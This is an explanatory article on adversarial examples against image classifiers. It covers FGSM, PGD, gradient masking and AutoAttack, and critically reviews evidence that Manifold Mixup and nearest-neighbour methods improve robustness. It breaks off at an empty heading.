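# Interpolated hidden representations and nearest-neighbour classifiers as defences against adversarial examples

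## What is an adversarial example, and how is a defence tested?

An adversarial example is an input with a small change deliberately chosen to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), faint noise was added to a photograph of a panda, and the image classifier GoogLeNet then labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. The noise corresponded to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, which is too small for a person to notice.

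Researchers have proposed many defences, and other researchers have broken most of them. Two families of defence use the features that a neural network computes before it produces an output. One trains the network on mixtures of those features. The other classifies an input by comparing its features with those of stored examples.

### Classifiers, features and two simple ideas

An image classifier takes pixel values as input and outputs one score per class. A neural network computes these scores in layers. Each layer multiplies the vector of numbers from the previous layer by learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. The vector at an intermediate layer is called the input's hidden representation, or its features. The last layer outputs the raw class scores, or logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, usually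 the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label.

Most experiments in the field use a few public image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in many more classes.

The k-nearest-neighbour rule (kNN) stores a set of labelled examples and gives a new input the majority label of the k examples closest to it. Closeness can be measured between raw pixels or between a network's features.

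Input mixup draws two training images and a random weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, then trains the network on the weighted average $\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$, with the two labels averaged in the same way. For example, an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog has the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". Manifold Mixup does the same averaging on hidden representations.

### How small is small?

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition. It starts with an image $x$ that the classifier $g$ correctly assigns to class $c$, a distance $d$ and a budget $\epsilon$. An image $z$ is an adversarial example if it lies within $\epsilon$ of $x$ under $d$, its pixel values are in the valid range of 0 to 1, and $g$ gives the highest score to a class other than $c$. The threat model is the set of images that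 the attacker may use.

"The label has changed" is a yes-or-no condition and offers a search no direction. Attackers therefore maximise a loss that grows as the classifier becomes less sure of the right answer:

$$\max_{z}\; L(g(z), c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x,z)\le\epsilon, \;\; z\in[0,1]^n .$$

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after this search. The measured value is an upper bound on the true value, because a better search might find an adversarial example that this search missed.

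The literature mostly uses two distances. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. In an image of four pixels, shifting every pixel by 0.03 gives an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.03 and an $\ell_2$ distance of $\sqrt{4\times 0.03^2}=0.06$. Shifting only one pixel, by 0.06, makes both distances 0.06. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03 therefore allows only the first change, while any $\ell_2$ budget that allows one also allows the other.

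The gap widens with image size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing every value by that much gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 that Croce and Hein use for the same images. To interpret a value of $\epsilon$, one needs to know the distance, the dataset and the pixel scale (some papers write 8 for 8/255).

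### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, makes a single move:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. FGSM moves every pixel in that direction by the full budget.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such a crude method works. A perturbation $\eta$ changes the output of a linear unit with weights $w$ by $w^\top\eta$. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have average magnitude $m$, choosing $\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ changes the output by $\epsilon m n$. With $\epsilon=0.03$, $m=0.01$ and 3,000 inputs, the change is 0.9, so thousands of changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. For logistic regression, a purely linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst possible perturbation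 within the $\ell_\infty$ budget. When the model had to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with $\epsilon=0.25$ raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Deep networks are only roughly linear, so the gradient at $x$ describes the loss only close to $x$. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the best perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient at each step. For the $\ell_\infty$ distance, the loop runs as follows.

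1. Start from a random point within $\epsilon$ of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip any pixel that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, or outside the legal range.
5. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

FGSM's single step can jump over an adversarial example that PGD would find. Suppose an image has one pixel, with value 0.50 and a budget of 0.10, and the classifier errs only between 0.53 and 0.57, with the loss highest at 0.55. The gradient at 0.50 is positive, so FGSM jumps to 0.60, past the range of errors. PGD with steps of 0.02, started at 0.50 for simplicity, moves to 0.52 and then to 0.54, which the classifier gets wrong. Further steps alternate between 0.56 and 0.54, both of which are misclassified. With thousands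 of pixels, FGSM can also fail because it chooses every pixel's direction at the start, and the best direction for one pixel can change once the others have moved.

The choice of attack can greatly change a network's measured accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested a CIFAR-10 network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples generated against the network's current state. At $\epsilon=8/255$, its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. For at least one test image in ten, therefore, PGD found an adversarial example within the budget and FGSM did not. Mądry and colleagues also trained networks on FGSM examples alone. At large budgets, these networks overfitted to FGSM and had no robustness to PGD,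 so high accuracy under FGSM is weak evidence of robustness.

### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD both need the network's gradients, which an outsider may not have. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights, or the weights without the training data. This last case matters for nearest-neighbour defences because the stored examples are part of the classifier, and an attacker may not have them.

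An attacker without gradients has two main options. The attacker can query the system many times, using its scores or labels to guide a search, or train a substitute network, attack that, and hope the result transfers. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 7 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 50.0% when the attacker had the network itself. The same attack reduced it to 64.2% when computed on an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% when computed on a copy trained only on ordinary images, which is only slightly below the accuracy with no attack. Mądry and colleagues, like many others, call these transferred attacks black-box, a term that does not indicate how much effort went into the attack.

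NIST studies white-box attacks, despite their strong assumptions, because they test the worst case. These attacks are also relevant because a defence that relies on the attacker not knowing how it works fails once the details leak.

### Gradient masking

Even with white-box access, PGD can fail to find adversarial examples that exist, because some defences spoil the gradient it follows. This is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some of these used operations that have no gradient, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within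 the budgets that the defenders had set.

Masking can also arise from rounding. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, every term in the gradient of the cross-entropy is close to zero, and the computer may round it to exactly zero. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant has this effect without changing the network's decisions. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images. A strong gradient attack on the cross-entropy reduced accuracy only to 79.67%, which made the network look almost perfectly robust. Attacks unaffected by the rounding reduced it to 40.22%.

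Athalye and colleagues list symptoms that should make a reader suspicious:

- one-step attacks do better than iterative ones;
- black-box attacks do better than white-box ones;
- an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient search finds none;
- a larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, shows the second symptom. In Croce and Hein's tests, three white-box attacks left it with 79.28%, 39.99% and 32.34% accuracy, while a black-box attack that uses no gradients left it with 20.44%.

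The plain kNN rule masks gradients by construction. Its majority vote changes only when the set of k nearest neighbours changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An unmodified PGD attack would therefore fail whether or not there were adversarial examples near the input.

### What a credible test looks like

A proper test of a defence uses an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence. If a component has no usable gradient, the attacker can run it normally in the forward pass and substitute a smooth approximation when computing gradients. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If the defence inspects a network's features, the attacker can take a natural image of another class and search for a perturbation that makes the input's features match that image's features at some inner layer.

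An attack described as adaptive can still be a poor test of a defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, although almost all of the defenders had run their own adaptive attacks. A common fault was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that fitting an attack to a defence cannot be automated.

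Automated attacks can provide a minimum test of a defence. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. They begin with steps of twice the budget, halve them when progress stalls, and restart from the best point so far. One maximises the cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled, which removes the rounding problem. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

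Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. The robust accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimal test for a new defence but do not claim it is the ultimate attack.

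It still had that role in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference ranking of robust models. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) relies on it for the same reason, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) pairs it with a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues that includes adaptive attacks, diverse attacks and proof that the search has converged. Researchers are also still working on its components. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, which Al-Najjar and Jelasity presented at a conference in April 2026, describes a variant that left one CIFAR-10 network with 67.44% accuracy after 275 seconds of computing. The slower attack that it imitates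 left 67.29% after 1,938 seconds.

NIST asks for evaluation against strong adaptive attacks, and notes that many past defences passed weak tests and then failed stronger ones. Together with current practice, this means testing a defence with AutoAttack or something at least as strong, and also with an adaptive attack designed for that defence. The adaptive attack matters more for nearest-neighbour classifiers, because three of AutoAttack's four components need gradients that a neighbour vote does not supply.

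### On and off the data manifold

Almost every random array of pixels looks like static, so natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. Researchers often picture that part as a thin, curved sheet, called the data manifold. One explanation of adversarial examples, given in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), is that the perturbation pushes an input off this sheet, into regions where the network has had no training.

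Several defences assume that adversarial examples lie off the manifold. If they do, replacing an input with nearby real examples should bring it back, and training on mixtures of examples should teach the network something about the gaps between them. But an altered image can also stay on the manifold, as a plausible picture that the classifier gets wrong, and a defence can't fix that error by returning the image to the manifold.

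The evidence for the manifold picture is mixed. The linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues does not rely on it, and requires only that a model have many inputs and respond to them roughly linearly. Athalye and colleagues describe how to attack a defence that first projects its input onto a manifold, by searching only among points that the projection leaves unchanged. One of the nine defences they studied, by Samangouei and colleagues, used such a projection. Athalye and colleagues report 0% accuracy for its underlying principle, although imperfections in the working system kept their attack from reducing accuracy below 55%. Relying on stored examples does not make a classifier immune either, since Wiyatno and colleagues list kNN among the models that researchers have already fooled.

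## How does training on interpolated hidden representations work?

Manifold Mixup is based on input mixup, which *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) introduced to stop large networks from memorising their training data. Ordinary training measures the loss only at the training images, so the network's output can change abruptly between them. Input mixup adds training points between pairs of these images, with labels that change gradually from one class to the other.

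Averaging the pixels of two photographs, though, produces something like a double exposure. Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Manifold Mixup*, moved the averaging inside the network, on the reasoning that deeper layers describe the content of an image, so a point halfway between two sets of features is more likely to be meaningful. An experiment in their 2018 preprint shows how much the choice of space can matter. A classifier was trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s on digits strongly tilted to one side or the other, then tested on digits closer to upright. Test accuracy was 63% without mixing and 66% with input mixup. It rose to 99% when the researchers averaged the underlying quantities that generated the images, such as the angle. No real network has access to those quantities, and Verma and colleagues did not offer the experiment as a test of Manifold Mixup.

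### The five steps

A network split at layer $k$ can be written as $f(x)=f_k(g_k(x))$, where $g_k$ turns an image into its features at layer $k$ and $f_k$ turns those features into a prediction. One training step of Manifold Mixup runs as follows.

1. Draw a layer $k$ at random from a set $S$ of eligible layers. Layer 0 is the input itself.
2. Run two minibatches (small random batches of training images) through the network as far as layer $k$.
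3. Draw a weight $\lambda$ and average the two sets of features with it. Average the labels with the same weight.
4. Run the mixed features through the remaining layers to get predictions.
5. Compute the loss against the mixed labels, and update the weights of all layers, including those before $k$.

With $\mathrm{Mix}_\lambda(a,b)=\lambda a+(1-\lambda)b$, the quantity that training minimises is

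$$L(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\;\mathbb{E}_{\lambda\sim\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)}\;\mathbb{E}_{k\sim S}\;\ell\big(f_k(\mathrm{Mix}_\lambda(g_k(x),g_k(x'))),\;\mathrm{Mix}_\lambda(y,y')\big).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over random draws, and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. If $S$ contains only layer 0, the method reduces to input mixup. In practice the second minibatch is a shuffled copy of the first, and one draw of $k$ and $\lambda$ applies to the whole minibatch. The method adds negligible computation.

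$\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$ is a symmetric probability distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method mixes. With $\alpha=1$, every value of $\lambda$ is equally likely, so 50% of draws fall between 0.25 and 0.75. With $\alpha=2$, about 69% fall in that range. With $\alpha=0.2$, most draws are close to 0 or 1, so most training points are nearly unmixed.

### A worked example

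Suppose that layer $k$ has only two units. An image of class A has the features (2, 0), an image of class B has the features (0, 4), and $\lambda$ is 0.7. The mixed features are

$$0.7\,(2,0)+0.3\,(0,4)=(1.4,\;1.2),$$

and the mixed label is (0.7, 0.3). For a prediction $(p_A,p_B)$, the cross-entropy is $-0.7\ln p_A-0.3\ln p_B$. A confident prediction of (0.9, 0.1) costs 0.76, while (0.7, 0.3) costs 0.61. Under an ordinary label of pure A, the order would be reversed: the confident prediction would cost 0.11 and the hesitant one 0.36. Training on mixtures therefore penalises overconfidence at points between the classes.

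The loss at this point cannot be lower than 0.61, whatever the model predicts. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) observes more generally that the mixup version of cross-entropy has a positive minimum on the training set, unlike ordinary cross-entropy, which can fall to zero. For pairs from different classes and $\alpha=1$, that minimum averages 0.5.

The gradient of the error at the mixed point also flows back to both images, weighted 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, the same proportions in which their features were mixed. The layers before $k$ thus learn to produce features that average well. Input mixup can't train features this way because it mixes fixed pixels before the first layer.

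### Why each class flattens

A second class-A image in the same example has the features (1.75, 0.5), which lie on the straight line between the features of the first two images. Mixing it with the class-B image at $\lambda=0.8$ gives (1.4, 1.2) again, but with the label (0.8, 0.2). The layers after $k$ can output only one prediction for that point, so they cannot match both labels.

Input mixup cannot remove a conflict of this kind. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) gives an example in which input mixup fails to fit the original training data for a similar reason, but proves that it does fit them under mild conditions. In Manifold Mixup, the earlier layers can remove the conflict by moving the second image's features to (2, 0).

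Spread in other directions does no harm. Put the second class-A image at (4, 1) instead, and take the classifier

$$p_A=0.8+0.1\,h_1-0.2\,h_2 ,$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two features. It gives 1 at both (2, 0) and (4, 1), 0 at (0, 4), and exactly the right proportion at every mixture. Mixing (4, 1) with (0, 4) at $\lambda=0.7$, for instance, gives (2.8, 1.9), where $p_A$ is 0.7. Class A can therefore vary along the line through (2, 0) and (4, 1), but it can't vary towards class B. Verma and colleagues call this loss of variation flattening.

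The paper's theorem generalises the example. Let the mixing layer have $D$ dimensions and the dataset $d$ classes. If $D\ge d-1$, the mixup loss can reach zero with a linear function (a matrix plus a constant) from features to labels. In the proof, all images of a class get the same feature vector, and the $d$ vectors are chosen so that a linear function maps each one to its class label. This function maps a weighted average of the vectors to the same weighted average of their labels, so every mixture gets the right label. Ten classes need nine dimensions, and three classes need only two, because the three vectors can be the corners of a triangle and any point inside a triangle is a unique mixture of its corners.

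If a layer has more dimensions than that, its features can still vary in the $D-d+1$ directions that the linear function ignores. In the example above, $D=d=2$, so there is one such direction. When $D=d-1$, there are none, and each class collapses to a single point.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The mappings before and after the mixing layer are unrestricted. The 2019 paper justifies this by letting the number of layers grow without limit. In effect, the proof can place each training image's features wherever it likes.
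- Mixing takes place at one layer, whereas the algorithm draws a new layer at each step.
- The loss is zero when the prediction equals the mixed label. Squared error has this property, but cross-entropy does not, as the floor of 0.61 showed.

The choice of loss affects the geometry too. *Pushing Boundaries* (Fisher, Meng and Papyan, 2024) examined the last layer of networks trained with input mixup. With squared error, the features of a mixed image were simple averages of class features, as in the linear picture. With cross-entropy, which most classifiers use, mixtures of different classes formed channels along the decision boundary instead.

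The theorem also does not fully explain the flattening. With ten classes and a layer of 1,024 units, the formula leaves 1,015 directions free and removes nine. Verma and colleagues write that in wide layers most directions will have no variation within a class, but their formula implies the reverse. The construction does not rule out other solutions either. In three or more dimensions, randomly placed lines almost never cross, so an unrestricted classifier could give every mixture its correct label without any flattening. Real networks are smoother than that, and near-misses between lines with different labels probably cause much the same pressure as crossings. Flattening is therefore plausible in practice, but whether it occurs has to be tested by experiment.

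Mixed labels can also conflict with the meaning of a mixed point. *inversedMixup* (2026) tested this in text by turning averaged sentence representations back into sentences and having people label them. Their labels often differed from the mixed labels, at every mixing ratio. Asking a language model to give each reconstructed sentence a single label reduced the problem and improved accuracy. Rearranging features can remove contradictions between soft labels, but it doesn't guarantee that the meaning of a point labelled 70% A matches that label.

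### How much flattening occurs?

To measure flattening, Verma and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST with several regularisers (methods that discourage memorisation). For Manifold Mixup, they mixed at one fixed hidden layer. They computed the singular values of each class's features at the first hidden layer. Singular values measure how far a set of vectors extends along perpendicular directions, starting with the longest. If a class's features are flat, they have a few large singular values and many small ones.

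| Training | Largest singular value | Sum of all others | Others ÷ largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 51.73 | 78.67 | 1.52 |
| Weight decay | 33.76 | 73.36 | 2.17 |
| Dropout | 28.83 | 77.47 | 2.69 |
| Input mixup | 33.46 | 66.89 | 2.00 |
| Manifold Mixup | 31.65 | 40.98 | 1.29 |

Manifold Mixup cut the sum of the smaller singular values by 48%, against 15% for input mixup. Part of the 48% drop comes from a change of scale, since halving every feature would halve every singular value without changing the shape. The ratio in the last column, calculated from the other two columns, removes the effect of scale. Manifold Mixup is the only method in the table that lowered this ratio, so its features became flatter, but the 48% figure overstates how much.

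Further experiments in the preprint used a narrow layer of 12 units after three wide ones, with mixing only at the narrow layer. Most of the singular values within each class became much smaller, while input mixup had no consistent effect. The singular values for the features of all classes together showed no clear change. The network had therefore kept the variation between classes and lost variation within them, as one would expect from the theorem. The effect was weaker when a narrow layer of 30 units came right after the first hidden layer. All these measurements date from 2018 and 2019 and are on MNIST, a much easier dataset than CIFAR-10.

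### Accuracy on unaltered images

Manifold Mixup's original purpose was to improve accuracy on ordinary test images, and it clearly did. The table gives Verma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test errors, averaged over five runs, for three residual networks (a standard design for image classifiers).

| Network | No mixup | Input mixup | Manifold Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet18 | 4.83% | 3.82% | 2.95% |
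| PreActResNet34 | 4.64% | 2.88% | 2.54% |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 3.99% | 2.92% | 2.55% |

On CIFAR-100, PreActResNet18 had an error of 24.01% without mixup, 22.11% with input mixup ($\alpha=1$) and 20.34% with Manifold Mixup ($\alpha=2$). The difference in $\alpha$ does not explain the result. Manifold Mixup was also more accurate in a separate, longer CIFAR-10 experiment with $\alpha=2$ for both methods, reaching 97.23% compared with 96.73% for input mixup.

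Verma and colleagues tested whether the benefit comes from the layers after the mixing, which see more varied features, or from the layers before it, which learn to produce better ones. They blocked the gradient at the mixing layer, so that earlier layers learned nothing from that step. The CIFAR-10 error of PreActResNet18 rose from 2.95% to 4.33%, compared with 3.82% for input mixup and 4.83% for no mixup. Most of the gain therefore disappears when the earlier layers can't adapt. Some of the lost accuracy may come from undertraining, however, because blocking the gradient also gives the early layers fewer updates overall.

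### Which layers, and how much mixing?

For the PreActResNets, the eligible layers were the input and the outputs of the first two blocks of layers. About a third of the training steps were therefore plain input mixup, and these steps mattered. In the longer CIFAR-10 experiment, different sets of eligible layers gave the following accuracies for PreActResNet18:

| Eligible layers (0 = input) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
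|---|---|---|
| None | 95.27% | 76.40% |
| 0 | 96.73% | 78.15% |
| 1 | 96.10% | 78.72% |
| 2 | 95.19% | 76.50% |
| 1, 2 | 96.35% | 78.69% |
| 0, 1, 2 | 97.23% | 79.60% |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 96.92% | 80.18% |

Mixing only at layer 2 was about as good as no mixing. On CIFAR-10, every set of layers that left out the input did worse than input mixup alone, though on CIFAR-100 some of them did better. The best results on both datasets came from mixing at both the input and hidden layers.

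Zhang and colleagues had seen something similar two years earlier when they mixed at a single fixed hidden layer on CIFAR-10. Every layer they tried had a higher error than input mixup (4.24%), ranging from 4.44% at the earliest layer to 5.95% at the fourth of five. Training without mixup gave 5.53%. Mixing hidden features worked when the layer was drawn at random at each training step, with the input among the options.

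Manifold Mixup was robust to the choice of $\alpha$ on CIFAR-10, where accuracy stayed between 96.76% and 97.23% as $\alpha$ went from 0.5 to 2. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, it reached 58.70% with $\alpha=0.2$ but only 48.14% with $\alpha=2$, well below the 55.52% of a network without mixup, evidently because strong mixing can make a hard task too hard to fit. *Learning Better Representations by Interpolating Hidden States*, a summary from Mila, the Montreal institute where several of the researchers worked, describes the method as very robust to the choice of layers and of $\alpha$, but the TinyImageNet results contradict this for $\alpha$.

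Researchers still use these settings. *DReS* (2025), which proposes a different regulariser, runs Manifold Mixup as a baseline with the original layers, $\alpha=2$ for CIFAR and $\alpha=0.2$ for TinyImageNet. *Enhancing Prostate Cancer Segmentation for Multi-Domain Generalization* (2026) treats mixing at only one layer per step as a limitation and mixes at several places in the network at once. Newer methods have mostly overtaken Manifold Mixup on plain accuracy. *OpenMixup* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared 16 mixing methods on 12 image datasets. Methods that optimise how each pair of images is combined almost always did better than fixed recipes such as Manifold Mixup, but they needed much more computation.

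### Flat features and perturbed inputs

The theorem concerns the features of training images and the averages of those features, while an attacker changes the pixels of an image that the network may never have seen. The theorem therefore doesn't show that compact, well-separated classes are hard to attack.

The gap is especially wide because the theorem assumes unrestricted mappings. $g_k$ could send a training image to the class-A point and an almost identical image to the class-B point, and the loss would stay at zero unless the second image was also in the training set. Ruling this out requires a limit on the Lipschitz constant of $g_k$, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, and the theorem provides no such limit. In the worked example, (2, 0) lies about 2.24 from the line where the classifier is undecided. An $\ell_2$ perturbation of up to 0.5 is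 guaranteed not to reach that line only if the Lipschitz constant is below about 4.5.

This gap appears in trained networks. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, without adversarial training, until the features of each class had almost shrunk to a point. They then attacked the training images with 10 steps of PGD at 8/255, which broke up the tight clusters. When the attack targeted a particular class, the perturbed features pointed almost exactly in the direction of that class's average. The networks were not trained with mixup, but their features were compact in the way the theorem describes in its extreme case, and small changes to the pixels still moved them from one class to another.

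Manifold Mixup trains the network only along the directions that lead from one example to another, so Verma and colleagues did not expect it to resist attacks that can move in any direction. In their tests, it improved robustness to FGSM attacks but not significantly to PGD attacks.

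## Does interpolating hidden representations make a network harder to fool?

Training with Manifold Mixup makes a network much harder to fool with a single gradient step, but little or no harder to fool with many steps. Most of the published figures come from single-step attacks, so they overstate how well the method works as a defence.

### Accuracy under FGSM

Verma and colleagues attacked their networks with white-box FGSM. They used PreActResNet18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a wide residual network for SVHN, a set of small photographs of house numbers. The table shows the share of test images that each network still classified correctly. The mixup networks saw no adversarial examples during training. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

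| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixup | 36.32% | – | 21.49% |
| Input mixup ($\alpha=1$) | 71.51% | 40.70% | 56.98% |
| Manifold Mixup ($\alpha=2$) | 77.50% | 44.96% | 65.91% |
| Adversarial training | 56.10% | – | 72.80% |

Manifold Mixup more than doubled accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on SVHN, compared with no mixup. Better accuracy on ordinary images explains almost none of this gain, since the three CIFAR-10 networks were within two percentage points of each other without an attack.

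Most of the gain in accuracy under attack came from input mixup, which added 35.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 35.5 on SVHN. Moving some of the mixing to hidden layers added another 6.0 points on CIFAR-10, 4.3 on CIFAR-100 and 8.9 on SVHN.

Even these extra points may not all come from mixing hidden layers. The Manifold Mixup networks trained on stronger mixtures ($\alpha=2$) than the input mixup networks ($\alpha=1$). The FGSM results do not include input mixup with $\alpha=2$, which would separate the effect of stronger mixing from that of mixing hidden layers. The FGSM results also have no error ranges, unlike the results on unaltered images, which are averages over five runs. A gap of 35 points is far too large to be luck, but luck could account for some of the 4.3 points on CIFAR-100.

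### The missing budget

Verma and colleagues give the FGSM formula but not the value of $\epsilon$ they used, and the same network can look fragile or robust depending on that value. In the earlier example of a linear unit with 3,000 inputs and weights of average magnitude 0.01, an $\epsilon$ of 0.03 shifted the output by 0.9. Half that value would shift it by 0.45. If an image's score is 0.6 above the decision threshold, only the larger $\epsilon$ causes an error.

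If the mixup networks and the ordinary network were all attacked with the same $\epsilon$, which is the natural assumption, the comparison among them still holds at that $\epsilon$. But readers need to know its value to compare the 77.50% with a figure from another paper.

### Is Manifold Mixup more robust than adversarial training?

In the table, Manifold Mixup scores 21 points higher than adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but this doesn't show that it is more robust. Verma and colleagues copied the 56.10% for adversarial training from Mądry and colleagues, who had trained and attacked a different network, with a budget of 8/255. Verma and colleagues don't confirm that they attacked the Manifold Mixup network with the same budget.

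On SVHN, adversarial training scored higher than Manifold Mixup, with 72.80% against 65.91%, and its figure is not marked as copied. On CIFAR-10, a network that combined adversarial training with another defence, Fortified Networks, kept 81.80% accuracy under FGSM, which was also higher than Manifold Mixup's.

Some of the CIFAR-10 gap, but not all of it, reflects accuracy on unaltered images. The network of Mądry and colleagues classified only 87.3% of these correctly, almost ten points below the Manifold Mixup network. Under FGSM it kept 64% of that accuracy, while the Manifold Mixup network kept 80% of its own.

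The main problem is that accuracy under FGSM is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and two upper bounds can't show which network is more robust unless both are tight. The bound was fairly tight for the adversarially trained network, whose accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. The Manifold Mixup network would be more robust at the same budget only if it kept more than 45.8% accuracy under a comparable PGD attack. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks lose almost all their accuracy under PGD at 8/255, and Verma and colleagues found that Manifold Mixup did not significantly improve robustness to PGD.

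### What happens with more steps?

Verma and colleagues took the FGSM results as evidence that Manifold Mixup moves the decision boundary away from the data in some directions. They warned readers not to confuse this with full robustness, which requires moving the boundary away in all directions.

They had also suggested how mixing might help without making a network truly robust. The mixed training points might overlap with some possible adversarial examples, so an attacker would have to search more directions, which would take more computation. FGSM can't use more computation because it always takes one step. A defence that only increased the computation an attack needs would therefore look strong against FGSM and weak against PGD, which is the pattern they found.

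Plotting accuracy against the number of PGD steps at a fixed budget would test this explanation. If mixing makes attacks require more computation, accuracy should fall more slowly than for an ordinary network, even if both end up near zero. The paper gives no PGD accuracy at any fixed budget, so it is unclear whether the improvement was zero or just small.

Zhang and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with input mixup on ImageNet in 2017. Input mixup helped against white-box FGSM, but an iterative version of the attack defeated networks trained with or without it.

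### The gradient-masking check

High accuracy under FGSM can also be a sign of gradient masking. To check for it, Verma and colleagues ran PGD for 200 steps of size 0.01, with no limit on the total change to the input. Accuracy fell to 1% for input mixup and to 0% for Manifold Mixup.

Athalye and colleagues list the failure of an unlimited attack as a symptom of masking. The unlimited attack succeeded here, which rules out severe masking, such as gradients that are zero for most images. The remaining 1% for input mixup is slightly above the expected zero, and a longer attack might have removed it.

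Milder masking could still pass the check. Over 200 steps of 0.01, a pixel can move by up to 2.0, which is about 64 times a budget of 8/255 and twice the distance from black to white on a scale from 0 to 1. With changes that large, an attack can succeed even if its directions are poor.

The linear unit shows how. Suppose that masking scrambles the gradient, so that its sign is right for 55% of the pixels and wrong for 45%. The wrong pixels cancel most of the effect of the right ones, and only a tenth of the full effect remains. FGSM with $\epsilon=0.03$ then shifts the output by 0.09 instead of 0.9, and will usually fail. The unlimited attack shifts it by

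$$0.1 \times 2.0 \times 0.01 \times 3{,}000 = 6.0 .$$

If the attack must keep pixels in the valid range, and the average pixel can change by 0.5, the shift is still 1.5. The unlimited attack succeeds easily, although masking has made FGSM ten times weaker.

Verma and colleagues call the check direct evidence that their results were not primarily due to gradient masking. The evidence is weaker than they claim, because the check tests gradients along a very long path, while FGSM depends on one gradient at the starting point. The PGD result is more informative because PGD follows gradients of the same network, recomputing them as it moves. If it finds adversarial examples that FGSM misses, the gradients are usable, and the FGSM score was high because a single step is a poor way to search. Whether the cause is gradient masking or a single-step search, the 77.50% overstates how robust the network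 is.

### Later tests with iterative attacks

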